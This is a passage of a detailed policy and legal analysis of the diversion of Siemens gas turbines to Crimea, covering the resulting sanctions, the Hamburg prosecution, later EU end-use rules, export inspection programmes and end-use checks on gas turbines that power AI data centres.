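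If that was the reasoning, SGTT could still have claimed damages from OAO TPE. But OAO TPE was insolvent, and SGTT would have struggled to put a figure on its loss, because it had sold the turbines at the agreed price and the harm was mainly to its parent's reputation. A fixed penalty in the contract would have removed the need to calculate the loss, but it would not have made OAO TPE able to pay.

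A foreign court or tribunal might have been more sympathetic to Siemens, but only Russian authorities could have removed the turbines from Crimea. A Russian court can refuse to enforce a foreign ruling that it considers contrary to Russian public policy. Since 2020, Russian law has also let Russian companies under foreign sanctions bring disputes to Russian courts even when the contract names a tribunal abroad.

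A seller in this position needs a remedy that works outside the buyer's country. Siemens could have asked for a guarantee from a bank in Frankfurt or Zurich, payable if TPE failed to show by a given date that the turbines were on their foundations at Taman. TPE might have refused, but Siemens would have known that before shipping anything. Instead, it found out how little the clause would help in court only after the turbines had reached Crimea.

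### The EU and US sanctions

On 4 August 2017, 25 days after Siemens first acknowledged the diversion, the Council of the European Union sanctioned three people and three companies, giving a separate reason for each.

| Listed | Role | Reason for the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Andrei Cherezov | Deputy energy minister | Shared responsibility for the decision to transfer the turbines |
| Evgeny Grabchak | Head of department, Energy Ministry | Responsible for developing electricity projects in Crimea |
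| Sergey Topor-Gilka | Head of both TPE companies | Led the negotiations with SGTT and was responsible for the transfer |
| OAO TPE | Buyer | Bought turbines declared to be for Taman and passed them to OOO TPE |
| OOO TPE | Owner in 2017 | Transferred the turbines for installation in Crimea |
| Interautomatika | Controls firm | Had contracts for building the plants and installing gas turbines |

The Council listed the six under a regulation against people who undermine Ukraine's territorial integrity. It did not list them for breaking the 2014 ban on supplying energy equipment for Crimea, which generally did not bind Russian companies. It reasoned that the power stations would give Crimea an independent electricity supply and so support its separation from Ukraine. The Council therefore did not have to prove that anyone had deceived Siemens, and it could list Grabchak for his work on Crimean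 electricity in general.

The Council nevertheless stated in the preamble that the supply of the turbines from Russia had breached the terms of the original sale, which it described as "from a company established in the Union to Russia". That description fits an export by Siemens in Germany better than a sale by SGTT, a Russian company, although the individual listings name SGTT as the supplier. The Council published this wording three months before TPE's lawyer told reporters that the turbines had come from Germany, so EU officials may already have known.

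The listings froze any assets the six had in the EU and barred the three people from travelling there. These measures probably had little effect on a Russian state builder and two Moscow officials. A freeze also forbids anyone in the EU to make money or goods available to those listed. After 4 August, Siemens in Germany could not lawfully sell TPE a spare part for any power station, even one in Siberia. Siemens had already announced voluntarily that it would refuse service, and the sanctions made that refusal a legal obligation.

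Russia's foreign ministry called the sanctions "hostile and groundless" and reserved the right to retaliate, according to DW's *EU imposes Russia sanctions over Siemens turbines* (2017). The ministry described the affair as a business disagreement that others had politicised. The EU's General Court, which hears challenges to sanctions, is not known to have annulled any of the listings, and the regulation is still in force.

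On 26 January 2018 the United States sanctioned OOO TPE, Cherezov, Grabchak and Topor-Gilka, having already sanctioned OAO TPE in 2015. It also sanctioned SGTT's minority owner, Power Machines, which the EU had left off its August list. Power Machines made equipment and had customers abroad, so it had more to lose from US sanctions than TPE did.

Neither round of sanctions stopped the project, and both Crimean plants were running at full capacity by March 2019. The sanctions probably mainly affected other firms, which could now see that they might lose their business in Europe or America if they helped TPE.

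### The Hamburg investigation

German prosecutors had been investigating the export since 2018, according to Duane Morris, and by December 2021 they had five suspects. Four were German, and three of those had worked for Siemens in Russia. The inquiry therefore included people close to the customer as well as anyone who had handled the shipment in Germany.

In March 2024 the prosecutors charged all five. They allege that the accused helped export the turbines from Hamburg to St Petersburg, knowing the turbines would end up in the two Crimean power stations (Reuters, 2024). One of the five still worked for Siemens at the time. All five contest the charges.

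The accused allegedly hoped to profit indirectly, through the variable part of their salaries, from the sale of the turbines and a possible contract to maintain them. Mind.ua's *Germany files charges over export of Siemens turbines to Crimea* reports this, citing the German magazine WirtschaftsWoche.

The alleged motive may also affect how serious the offence is. A spokeswoman for the prosecutors spoke of "commercial violations" of the Crimea embargo and of complicity in them, according to TASS's *Hamburg Prosecutor's Office files charges against five people for turbine supply*. "Commercial" is probably a translation of *gewerbsmäßig*, a German legal term for offending repeatedly to earn a continuing income. This aggravated form of a sanctions offence carries at least a year in prison. Prosecutors could use facts such as bonuses tied to sales and a long maintenance contract to prove it.

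The maintenance contract is also a weak point in the prosecution's account. Siemens could not lawfully service the turbines in Crimea, so anyone who knew they were going there would have had to expect either that Siemens would break the ban for years or that another firm would do the work. Selling spare parts through other countries, as Vedomosti's sources had suggested, would have earned the accused less than an ordinary service agreement.

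Siemens is not a defendant. A spokesperson told Brussels Signal in 2025 that the case was not directed against the company. German criminal law applies only to individuals, although the authorities can fine a company for offences by its managers. No such fine has become public in this case.

Siemens maintains that TPE misled it, but it has changed its account of when it found out. According to Mind.ua, a representative said in 2024 that the company had learned "only in 2016 and 2017" that its Russian partner had moved several of the turbines to Crimea. No turbine was in Crimea in 2016, so the representative presumably meant the first signs of the plan. But in July 2017 Siemens still denied having had any reason to expect the move.

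A spokesperson also told Reuters that Siemens had supported the authorities since it first learned of the case in 2016. Duane Morris dates the start of the investigation two years later. The authorities may have made informal inquiries before then, or the spokesperson may have meant the diversion rather than the criminal case.

### What the prosecutors must prove about knowledge

Exporting gas turbines to Russia was legal in 2015, as Duane Morris points out. Prosecutors must therefore show that the turbines were meant for Crimea and that the accused knew it. The intended destination should be fairly easy to show, because OAO TPE had agreed to resell all four turbines to OOO TPE before the first shipment left Hamburg. But that contract was between two TPE companies, so it is evidence against people at Siemens only if someone told them about it.

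German criminal law normally punishes only intentional acts. A person acts intentionally if they know the turbines will go to Crimea, or if they see a real possibility of this and accept it. A manager who believed TPE and carelessly overlooked contrary evidence has not committed this crime, although negligence can lead to an administrative fine.

The EU regulation sets a lower threshold, because it excuses only people who had "no reasonable cause to suspect" a breach. Someone at Siemens who had good reason to be suspicious would therefore have no excuse under the regulation, but could still be innocent of the crime. An acquittal would not necessarily mean that Siemens had checked its customer properly.

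The public warnings of 2015 are at most indirect evidence that the accused knew about the diversion. The prosecutors could show that an accused person read the Vedomosti report or knew that four turbines were too many for Taman. The defence could reply that TPE had promised in writing not to use the turbines in Crimea, and that the German government had raised no objection to the sale. The assurances do not prove innocence, since people who knew about the diversion would also have wanted the paperwork to look right. But to prove knowledge, the prosecutors probably need more direct evidence, such as a message in which one of the accused treats Crimea as the real destination.

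Anyone who learned only after the last turbine left Hamburg in January 2016 that the turbines were meant for Crimea could not have intended an illegal export. But according to TASS, the prosecutors' spokeswoman said the accusation covered the sale and supply of the turbines between 2015 and 2017. That period includes the handover in August 2016, when the public evidence against TPE was much stronger.

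The ban applies to EU citizens abroad, so a German manager who took part in the handover could have broken it even in St Petersburg. The same is true of the fifth accused, whom Duane Morris describes as Swiss but who, according to Reuters, is also French and therefore an EU citizen.

### The decision to try two of the five

On 14 March 2025 the Hamburg regional court ordered a trial for two former Siemens executives and dropped the case against the other three. It had not found sufficient grounds to try those three, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Two ex-Siemens execs to be tried in Germany over Russia sanctions violations* (2025), a Reuters story. The court did not name any of them. Siemens told Brussels Signal that the two executives no longer worked there.

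A German court decides from the written case file whether to open a trial, and it does not have to be convinced of guilt. In a 2009 case published by HRRS, an online journal of German criminal law, the Federal Court of Justice said that judges should filter out clearly hopeless cases at this stage. If doubt remains, they should normally hold the trial, because witnesses and a full hearing are better suited to resolving it.

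The decision to try the two executives thus shows only that the court saw a realistic prospect of conviction. The court thought the evidence against the other three too weak to meet even that test. Since the sale, the shipment and the destination were the same for all five, the difference probably lies in what each person knew or did. Perhaps only two of them wrote or received something incriminating.

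The prosecutors appealed the decision to drop the three cases. In such appeals, the higher regional court decides whether to open the trial, according to *Hintergrund* (2016), a press note from the Landgericht Duisburg, another German regional court. The prosecutors have some reason for optimism, because the Federal Court of Justice prefers a trial where doubts remain. In a 2009 case, it reversed a Munich court's refusal and opened the trial itself.

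Since then, no appeal ruling, trial date or verdict has become public. The appeal may have delayed the trial of the two executives, because the evidence against all five is largely the same and a court would want to hear it only once. Even a prompt trial would have come nearly ten years after the last turbine left Hamburg. Witnesses will remember less after so long, and the court has little hope of getting evidence or testimony from TPE in Moscow.

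### Consequences for the buyer, the seller and individuals

The authorities acted fastest against the people they were least able to hurt. Times in the table are measured from 27 June 2017, when the first pair of turbines reached Crimea.

| Who | Consequence | Time after arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Both TPE companies, Interautomatika and three Russians | EU sanctions | 5 weeks |
| Siemens | Moscow court rejects its claim | Under 6 months |
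| OOO TPE, Power Machines and three Russians | US sanctions | 7 months |
| Five people in the German case | Criminal charges | 6 years, 9 months |
| Two of the five | Court orders a trial | 7 years, 8 months |

The Council could impose sanctions quickly because it could rely on public facts and its own political judgment, without proving what anyone had known. A criminal court needs that proof for each person separately, and the investigation alone took about six years.

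The buyer, OOO TPE, kept the turbines and finished the plants. Sanctions bar Topor-Gilka and the two officials from travelling to the EU and restrict what they can own there and in the United States. No Russian court is known to have punished anyone for breaking the promise to SGTT.

Siemens paid no known fine and, since the Moscow court did not reverse the sale, presumably kept the money it received for the four turbines. Its losses were commercial, including the lost sale of the three turbines still on order. In 2020 Siemens spun off the turbine business as Siemens Energy. SGTT was sold at the end of 2022, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Germany investigates Siemens employees' involvement in Crimean sanctions violations* (2024), but by then many Western companies had left Russia because of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

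The two former executives have the most at stake because they could go to prison. Three others spent years under investigation before the court dropped their cases, and the appeal could still bring them to trial. Yet the threat of prosecution probably did little to deter anyone in 2015. Siemens managers would have earned any bonus on the sale within a year or two, while a criminal trial was a remote prospect that required outsiders to find the turbines and prosecutors to obtain the company's internal messages.

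## How the rules on end-use checks have changed, 2018 to 2026

The EU made its main changes to the rules on end-use checks only after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. By the time it made these changes, it had banned many more exports to Russia, and its main concern was buyers in other countries who sent goods on to Russia.

Most of the new rules make sellers collect more promises, keep better evidence of their inquiries or face heavier penalties. As before, only a few government programmes send someone to look at the goods. Germany's programme covers weapons and the American one covers goods under US export rules, so neither would normally inspect a German gas turbine sold for a civilian power station.

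### A compulsory clause against re-export

Since 20 March 2024, EU exporters of certain goods have had to forbid their buyers to re-export them to Russia. The rule is Article 12g of Regulation 833/2014, the EU's main sanctions regulation on Russia. Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs explains in *‘No re-export to Russia’ clause becomes mandatory for EU operators* that the rule is aimed at goods that go to a third country first.

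The rule covers only a few kinds of goods. Fieldfisher, a law firm, lists goods related to aviation and jet fuel, firearms, and "common high priority items", which are mainly electronics and machinery that Russia wants for its weapons. Exporters can leave the clause out when the buyer is in a partner country. In July 2024 the European Commission (2024) named eleven partner countries, including Britain, Switzerland, Japan and the United States.

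The contract must also provide adequate remedies for a breach, such as termination and penalties, according to Thomson Reuters. The law firm Clifford Chance (2024) says an exporter can break the rule by omitting the clause, failing to back it with adequate remedies, or not reporting a suspected breach to the authorities.

Article 12g would not have applied to the Taman sale. A power-station turbine fits none of the three groups of goods, and TPE was taking the turbines from Russia to Crimea, not bringing them into Russia from elsewhere. Siemens already had a stricter term than Article 12g requires, because its final-destination clause confined the turbines to one Russian region.

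A similar rule for Crimea would still have added a remedy, but that remedy would have been worth little against OAO TPE, which was insolvent. Article 12g does not appear to require security from a third party, such as a bank guarantee.

The duty to report would have been more useful. Siemens dates its first reliable signs of a breach to September 2016, about nine months before the turbines left for Crimea. A report then would have given the German authorities a formal reason to ask where the turbines were and who owned them. They might not have learned much new from it, since President Putin reportedly gave Sigmar Gabriel his assurance about the turbines in the same month. But it would have created a dated record of what Siemens suspected and made it harder for the government to do nothing.

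### Criminal penalties

Directive 2024/1226, in force since 19 May 2024, sets minimum standards across the EU for sanctions crimes and their punishment. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes Article 3 of the directive as a list of offences covering most kinds of sanctions violation. Germany missed the 2025 deadline for putting the directive into national law. The Bundestag passed the necessary act on 15 January 2026, and it was published on 5 February.

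According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, many breaches that used to bring only an administrative fine are now crimes under the act if they are intentional, and the maximum fines are much higher. KPMG Law's *AWG amendment provides for tougher penalties for sanction violations* (2026) adds that the act creates new offences.

The act changes almost nothing for the people accused in Hamburg. Knowingly exporting a turbine for use in Crimea was already a crime in 2015, and a new criminal law cannot apply to earlier conduct. The prosecutors' difficulty is still proving what each person knew.

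The directive also makes gross negligence a crime when the goods are dual-use, as an article on the legal site Mondaq noted before the German act passed. A turbine for an ordinary civilian power station is not normally a dual-use item, so a manager who overlooked the failed tender and the excess capacity but sincerely believed TPE would still not be committing a crime.

The higher fines might have had more effect, because the risk of a large fine on the company would have given the board in Munich a reason to ask its own questions before the turbines left Hamburg.

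### Responsibility for foreign subsidiaries

In June 2024 the EU began to require parent companies to use their "best efforts" to stop non-EU subsidiaries from undermining its sanctions. This duty is in Article 8a of the same Russia regulation, and the Commission issued further guidance on it in August 2025 (Baker McKenzie, 2025). The EU also added such a duty to the separate Crimea ban in 2025, although McCann FitzGerald's *EU Sanctions against Russia and Belarus* treats the Russia and Belarus sanctions as the only ones that have it.

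The duty addresses the loophole that critics saw in 2015 in a sale by a Russian joint venture. The loophole mattered for the handover in August 2016, which took place in Russia between Russian companies, but it did not cover the export from Hamburg.

According to Hughes Hubbard's *European Commission Releases FAQs on the “Best Effort” Obligation under EU Sanctions*, the Commission says a parent company can be liable if it knows what a subsidiary is doing and lets it continue. A parent that claims it did not know must show it carried out appropriate due diligence. The 2014 Crimea ban excused a seller with "no reasonable cause to suspect" a breach but did not specify how much the seller had to ask. Under the Commission's reading, a parent that made no inquiries cannot use that excuse.

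How much a parent must do depends on its "degree of effective control", according to another article on Mondaq. Siemens owned 65% of SGTT, so it could hardly have argued that it had no power to delay the handover. The case of Interautomatika is less certain, because Siemens held 45.7% of the shares and two seats on the supervisory board. It might have argued that it did not control the firm and owed no such duty.

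Of the new rules the EU has written, this one would probably have made the most difference at Taman. The Commission's guidance includes the phrase "all actions necessary and feasible", and Siemens could certainly have visited the site, which was an empty field in southern Russia. Under this rule, Siemens would have had to consider in July 2016 how it would later justify letting SGTT deliver four turbines to an insolvent customer whose power station had no builder. But the guidance does not expressly require a visit, and a company could still try to satisfy it with letters from the buyer.

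### Tankers, Kyrgyzstan and the Beloglazov ruling

In April 2026 the EU applied the same approach to oil tankers, some of which had ended up in the fleet that Russia uses to avoid sanctions on its oil. Under *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/506*, a seller must screen everyone involved in a sale and include a clause that bars the buyer from passing the ship to Russia. The seller is not liable if the buyer later breaks that clause, provided the seller acted honestly and had no information pointing to a plan to evade the sanctions.

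That condition would have been the main point of dispute in the Taman case. Siemens had the clause and the written promises, but it also had the Vedomosti report of June 2015, which a court might well have counted as information even though its sources were anonymous.

The tanker rule also makes the buyer liable for a breach. This is fair to an honest seller, but it would not have deterred TPE, which had no obvious business in the EU to lose.

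The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) No 833/2014*, dated 23 July 2026, would extend similar protection to sellers of liquefied-gas tankers and require them to notify the authorities of a sale. Notification helps only if an official then checks the buyer's story. Siemens voluntarily did something close to notifying when it consulted the German government before signing.

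The April package also banned exports of certain communications equipment and metalworking machines from the EU to Kyrgyzstan, because Kyrgyzstan had not stopped them from reaching Russia. This kind of ban does not depend on promises. According to Arendt's *EU adopts 20th package of restrictive measures against Russia*, it was the first use of a power to restrict exports to a whole country. The equivalent in 2015 would have been a ban on selling large gas turbines anywhere in Russia. That would have made the Hamburg shipments illegal whatever TPE promised, but it would also have blocked sales to honest customers, such as the petrochemical company in Tatarstan that bought the same model in 2017.

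In July 2026 the EU's General Court rejected Dimitry Beloglazov's challenge to his sanctions listing. The EU had listed him for a scheme to buy out the Russian businessman Oleg Deripaska's stake in a company that held 28.5 million frozen shares in Strabag, an Austrian builder. Lester (2026) reports in *EU General Court rejects Beloglazov’s Russia de-listing case* that the court held that a person facilitates sanctions circumvention by making such an operation easier. It rejected his arguments that the deal had no link to the EU and depended on obtaining a sanctions licence.

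OAO TPE also used a change of owner to escape a restriction, in this case a contractual one, when it resold the turbines to its sister company. On the court's reading, the EU could probably list the people who arranged such a resale or the firm that shipped the goods. But it could do so only after discovering the scheme, and in 2017 it listed TPE and its managers within five weeks without this ruling.

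### Germany's inspections of exported weapons

Germany has a programme for inspecting exports in the buyer's country, but it covers only weapons. According to Bundesregierung (2026), the German government's report on arms exports in 2025, a foreign state that wants to buy small arms, light weapons or certain other firearms from Germany must agree to a later inspection before Germany grants the export licence. The rule applies to countries outside the EU and NATO, apart from a few close partners. Staff from BAFA, the German export-control office, and the local embassy then visit the buyer and check that it still has the weapons.

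If a country refuses the visit or has passed the weapons on, Germany in principle stops selling it weapons and closely related equipment until the country puts the matter right. This remedy is stronger than the one Siemens had, because it affects future purchases and does not require a court in the buyer's country.

The programme is small. GKKE, a joint body of Germany's Protestant and Catholic churches that reviews arms exports, counts twelve inspections between 2017 and 2023, none of which led to a complaint. Officials visited seven countries in 2024 and four in 2025 (Indonesia, India, Singapore and Brazil), but the results are not public.

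Twelve clean inspections are weak evidence of how often buyers break their promises. Even if one buyer in ten had passed weapons on, there would be about a 28% chance that twelve inspections of randomly chosen buyers would all come out clean. The programme may also deter dishonest buyers. GKKE cites a report in the newspaper Die Welt that the prospect of an inspection deterred an Arab customer.

TPE would have faced a similar choice if Siemens had needed a licence that required consent to inspections. If TPE had refused in March 2015, Siemens would have had a clear warning while it could still withdraw from the deal. But exporting a civilian turbine to Taman required no such licence, so the German government had no occasion to demand consent. GKKE wants to extend inspections to larger weapons systems and other military equipment, but that would still leave out power stations.

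German inspectors check whether the named buyer still has the goods. An inspector who found the turbines in the Krasnodar region in late 2016 might therefore have been satisfied, even if there was no power station there. To find the problem, the inspector would have had to ask for proof of ownership or compare the site with the buyer's plans.

### The US Commerce Department's checks

The American programme is much larger and also covers ordinary commercial goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, can check any export subject to its rules, even one that needs no licence.

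The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), published in May, describes how end-use checks work. Analysts in the United States search shipping and licensing records for risky exports. An officer, usually based at a US embassy, visits the foreign buyer to see whether the goods are there and in use as intended. The check then receives one of three ratings. "Favourable" means the buyer is complying, and "unfavourable" means there are signs of a breach. "Unverified" means the officer could not finish the check, for example because the buyer refused access or could not be found.

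| Programme | Goods | Latest count | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| German inspections | Small arms, light weapons and some other firearms | Four countries visited in 2025 | Not published (none of 12 in 2017–2023) |
| US Commerce, all checks | Goods under its export rules | 1,840 in fiscal year 2025 | Not given in the annual report |
| US Commerce, checks related to Russia and Belarus | Goods under its export rules | 676 in fiscal years 2022 and 2023 | 6% unfavourable, 14% unverified |

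About one in five of the checks related to Russia and Belarus therefore failed to confirm the buyer's account. Analysts deliberately choose suspicious exports to check, so this figure does not estimate the share of all exports that are diverted. The State Department's separate programme for military exports, Blue Lantern, found problems more often. Slightly under a third of the cases it closed in fiscal year 2025 were unfavourable, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

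An American-style check would have suited the turbines better than a German one, because the American officer also asks how the goods are being used. The four turbines were all present in storage, but there was no power station beside them and nobody was using them as intended. If TPE had turned an officer away while it was refitting them in early 2017, the check would have been rated "unverified". That rating should put a buyer on a watch list, which leads to closer scrutiny of its later purchases. At the time, TPE was still waiting for three more turbines and some auxiliary equipment.

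Timing is a weakness of the programme. Only 54 of the 1,840 checks in fiscal year 2025 took place before shipment, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*. The other 97% came after delivery, when the Bureau can punish a buyer but may not be able to get the goods back. Some checks come very late, and one analyst was selecting exports up to five years old. By comparison, TPE moved the turbines ten months after it received them.

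The Bureau also checks only a tiny share of exports. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026), published in June, found 174 post-shipment checks for almost 1.8 million exports to China and Hong Kong in fiscal year 2024, or about one in 10,000. The low rate matters less for large turbines than for microchips. An analyst choosing which exports to check would have had obvious reason to pick four machines worth €111 million, bound for a site 16 km from Crimea after a newspaper had reported that they were going to Crimea.

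The Bureau did not carry out every check it approved, and its follow-up was unreliable. Officers never carried out 23 of the 642 post-shipment checks approved for China and Hong Kong over five years, and managers learned of this only from the auditors. Among the 94 unverified checks related to Russia and Belarus, staff failed to put 15 parties on the watch list and added another only after 706 days. One Hong Kong company did not respond to the request for a check and had no premises at its supposed location. The officer recommended adding it to a public list of unverified companies, but nobody nominated it.

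The Bureau agreed to most of the auditors' recommendations, and it has asked Congress for money to post 40 more export control officers abroad, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. More officers would allow more visits but would not help with the watch list, which staff in the United States maintain.

### The Super Micro case

A recent case in the AI chip trade tests whether buyers' assurances still fail as they did at Taman. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to illegally send China $2.5 billion worth of servers made by the American company Super Micro. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which helped lead the investigation, the servers went through "cut-out" companies in Southeast Asia, which stood in for the real customer. The Bureau calls it the largest case of semiconductor smuggling ever.

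If the charges are true, the method was much the same as at Taman. A buyer in a permitted place took delivery, so the destination looked lawful on paper, and the goods then went on to a forbidden place. The servers were worth roughly 20 times as much as the four turbines and were far easier to move.

One of the accused, Yih-Shyan Liaw, was a co-founder, executive vice president and board member of Super Micro. The Hamburg prosecutors likewise allege that people at Siemens knew where the turbines were going. Neither allegation has been proved in court, but both point to a problem that more paperwork cannot solve. Rules such as Article 12g rely on the seller to obtain promises from the buyer and to report any breach. A senior person at the seller who is part of the scheme can accept false promises and keep quiet about the warning signs.

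An outside inspector does not depend on the seller's honesty in the same way. The annual report does not mention whether any officer visited the Southeast Asian companies before the investigation, so the case is not evidence that inspections failed. A visit would also have had to come at the right time, because servers, unlike an installed gas turbine, can be trucked out of a building overnight.

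## End-use checks on gas turbines for AI clusters, 2024 to 2026

An AI cluster is a large group of AI chips that work together at one site and draw power as one load. Local grids often cannot supply enough electricity in time, so builders have turned to gas turbines. Most of these purchases are lawful, and no diversion like the one from Taman has become public. But a manufacturer selling a turbine for a cluster depends on what the buyer tells it, as Siemens did.

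### How AI sites obtain turbines

An AI company can order turbines from a manufacturer, buy electricity from a developer that owns them, or lease small ones that arrive on trailers.

Ordering from a manufacturer takes the longest. GE Vernova (2026), the former power business of General Electric, reported that customers had ordered or reserved 122 gigawatts (GW) of its gas equipment by the end of September, up from 116 GW three months earlier. It expected the total to reach at least 130 GW by the end of the year. The total includes slot reservations, which hold a place in the production queue for customers that have not yet placed a firm order.

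In a round-up of manufacturers' results, Jaffe (2026) reported a 2031 delivery date for GE Vernova and backlogs of 69 GW for Siemens Energy and 35 GW for Mitsubishi's large turbines. In one quarter, GE Vernova had shipped 3 GW and signed 20 GW of orders and reservations. Siemens Energy was "booked out" to 2028, according to S&P Global. In June it raised its forecast for the world market from 90–100 GW a year to 110–120 GW, as demand from data centres surged.

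Long waits for delivery weaken any end-use promise a buyer makes when it signs. The last of TPE's turbines left Hamburg about ten months after TPE ordered them, but a customer that reserves a turbine in 2026 for delivery in 2031 may not yet know where it will stand or whose chips it will power. Long queues also make a turbine, or a place in the queue, valuable to resell. A manufacturer would probably learn more by asking again just before shipment than by writing a more detailed promise into the original contract.

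A developer that sells electricity to a data centre adds another company between the turbine manufacturer and the chips. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026), a cost study of US sites, cites a New York Times report from December 2024 on Exxon's plans to sell electricity to data centres. The manufacturer's contract would then bind the developer, and the AI company would appear only in a separate electricity contract that the manufacturer might never see. Siemens had a similar problem with OAO TPE, whose promises did not bind the sister company that took the turbines to Crimea.

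Leasing is usually the quickest way to get turbines because they are already built. The leasing company still owns them and can send them to another customer when the lease ends.

### Counting xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

Elon Musk's company xAI began building a data centre called Colossus 1 in South Memphis, Tennessee, in the spring of 2024. Local suppliers could not provide enough power, so xAI made up the difference with dozens of gas turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) surveyed the site from the air with the flying organisation SouthWings and counted 35 turbines, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Natural Gas Power Grab for Musk AI Data Center in Memphis*. Thermal images showed at least 33 running. In April 2025 SELC told the county health department that the turbines had a combined capacity of 421 MW and that xAI had no air permit for them.

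That is an average of 12 MW per turbine, about a sixteenth of the output of one SGT5-2000E. SELC was preparing a legal case, so it had an interest in a high count, but it also released the thermal images. xAI's later actions were consistent with the count. After SELC gave notice of its intent to sue, xAI removed the turbines that had no permit and obtained permits for the other 15, according to Earthjustice's *NAACP Threatens Lawsuit Over xAI’s Unpermitted Gas Turbines in Mississippi*.

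The thermal images showed that the turbines were in use, which the photographs from Crimea did not. The images did not show how much electricity the turbines produced, so 421 MW is the most they could have supplied rather than their measured output.

xAI put the turbines for its next data centre, Colossus 2, in Southaven, Mississippi, across the state line from the chips in Memphis. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech for running 27 turbines there without a permit (Earthjustice, *NAACP Sues xAI for Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plant*). Thermal images from late January 2026 had shown at least 15 running (DroneXL, 2026). The others may have been idle that day or arrived later. A month after suing, the NAACP asked for an injunction and said xAI had added more turbines (Earthjustice, *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air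 Pollution*).

Thermal images taken over Southaven can show how many turbines are hot, but not where their electricity goes. The evidence that it goes to Memphis comes from other sources, including xAI officials, who had said they planned on "copying and pasting" their turbine strategy to power Colossus 2.

Some researchers use turbines to estimate the number of chips. Epoch AI, a research group, combines land-use maps, gas-turbine permits and images of cooling equipment, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. If a company runs turbines without permits, an estimate based on permits alone would be too low. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of Colossus and of a data centre in the United Arab Emirates with public information about them, and concludes that nobody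 should rely only on official timelines, permits and company publications.

### Checking location and checking use

An end-use check on a gas turbine for an AI cluster must establish where the turbine is, what load it feeds and who controls that load. The turbine can be at the site named in the contract and still power something the buyer has concealed. In the Taman case, checking the location was enough, because identifying the turbines in Sevastopol revealed the breach.

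The size of a site's electrical load is only a rough guide to what the site does. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider a site with 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a yardstick for computing power. The site draws about 10 MW around the clock, but so might a paper mill, a metal smelter or a cryptocurrency mine. They cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines, some as large as 500 MW. An inspector could easily tell a smelter from a data centre by going inside, but telling one kind of computing from another takes more work because the inspector has to identify the chips.

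It is harder to find out who controls the chips. One company may own them, another may run the building and a third may use them over the internet. Epoch AI treats nearby buildings as one AI data centre if they share a hardware owner or a facility operator. That definition works for a public database, but a rule about who may train powerful AI models would also have to cover the remote user. A new user can take over within minutes, without anyone moving equipment that an observer could photograph.

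Power readings can indicate something about what the chips are doing, but they cannot identify the user. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) cites work by Kimpson and colleagues, who could distinguish training a model from running a finished one by the rhythm of the site's power use. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) consider such high-level measurements useful but too coarse to verify compliance by themselves.

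### Which rule would such a check serve?

The EU's Crimea ban made an otherwise lawful turbine sale illegal because of where the turbine would run. No known rule makes a turbine sale illegal because the turbine will power AI chips. The dispute in Southaven is about air pollution, and the turbines would need the same permit if they supplied a hospital.

Checking a buyer's power supply could help enforce existing rules on chips, such as the US export rules that the accused in the Super Micro case allegedly broke. A company that says it will run 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, needs roughly 20 MW of electricity. If it cannot say where that power will come from, the seller has a red flag before shipping anything. A front company could still pass the check by renting space in a real data centre for a few months.

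A rule that depends more directly on electricity exists only as a proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a treaty drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit. Owners would have to register any cluster with at least the computing power of 16 H100s. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Authorities would monitor electricity use and inspect sites that drew an unusual amount.

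*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) had earlier suggested monitoring energy use with devices that measure grid activity or with grid data obtained by espionage. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include some monitoring of power consumption. Their comparison has several categories for chips but none for sales of turbines or generators.

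The closest serious proposal comes from Baker and colleagues, who suggest that suppliers' public statements and private documents could help reveal hidden data centres, which need many specialised components besides chips. They treat this as a supplement because they consider such methods either too narrow or clearly possible to evade. A forum post, *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, borrows from anti-money-laundering checks and lists generators among the purchases to track. Its author took the suggested data sources from GPT and warns readers not to treat them as a ready-made list.

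Monitoring suppliers works best when there are few of them. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) recommends monitoring the few firms that make suitable pressure vessels, and the ships that lay power cables. Large gas turbines also come from a few manufacturers. Small turbines and engines have more makers and a bigger second-hand market, so their sales records would be harder to collect.

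Delivery times are a much weaker signal. A 2025 report on data-centre security, described in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, predicted mysteriously long waits for Chinese generators and transformers, and would treat them as a sign that China was quietly keeping components for its own sites. But GE Vernova's deliveries now stretch to 2031, so ordinary demand would explain long waits at least as well.

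### How many AI chips could 940 MW run?

The number of chips that the two Crimean power stations could power with their planned 940 MW depends on the power needed per chip, including its share of the server and cooling. Parshall gives figures for three kinds of server, assuming they run at about 80% of their rated power and cooling adds 60%.

| Chip | Power per chip, including cooling | Chips on 940 MW |
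|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.6 kW | 580,000 |
| Blackwell, air-cooled (B200) | 2.3 kW | 420,000 |
| Blackwell, liquid-cooled (GB200) | 1.9 kW | 500,000 |

For example, a server with eight B200s draws about 18 kW at the meter, or 2.25 kW per chip, so 940,000 kW can power about 418,000 B200s. By Parshall's conversion, eight B200s have the computing power of 18 H100s, which makes 418,000 B200s equivalent to about 940,000 H100s.

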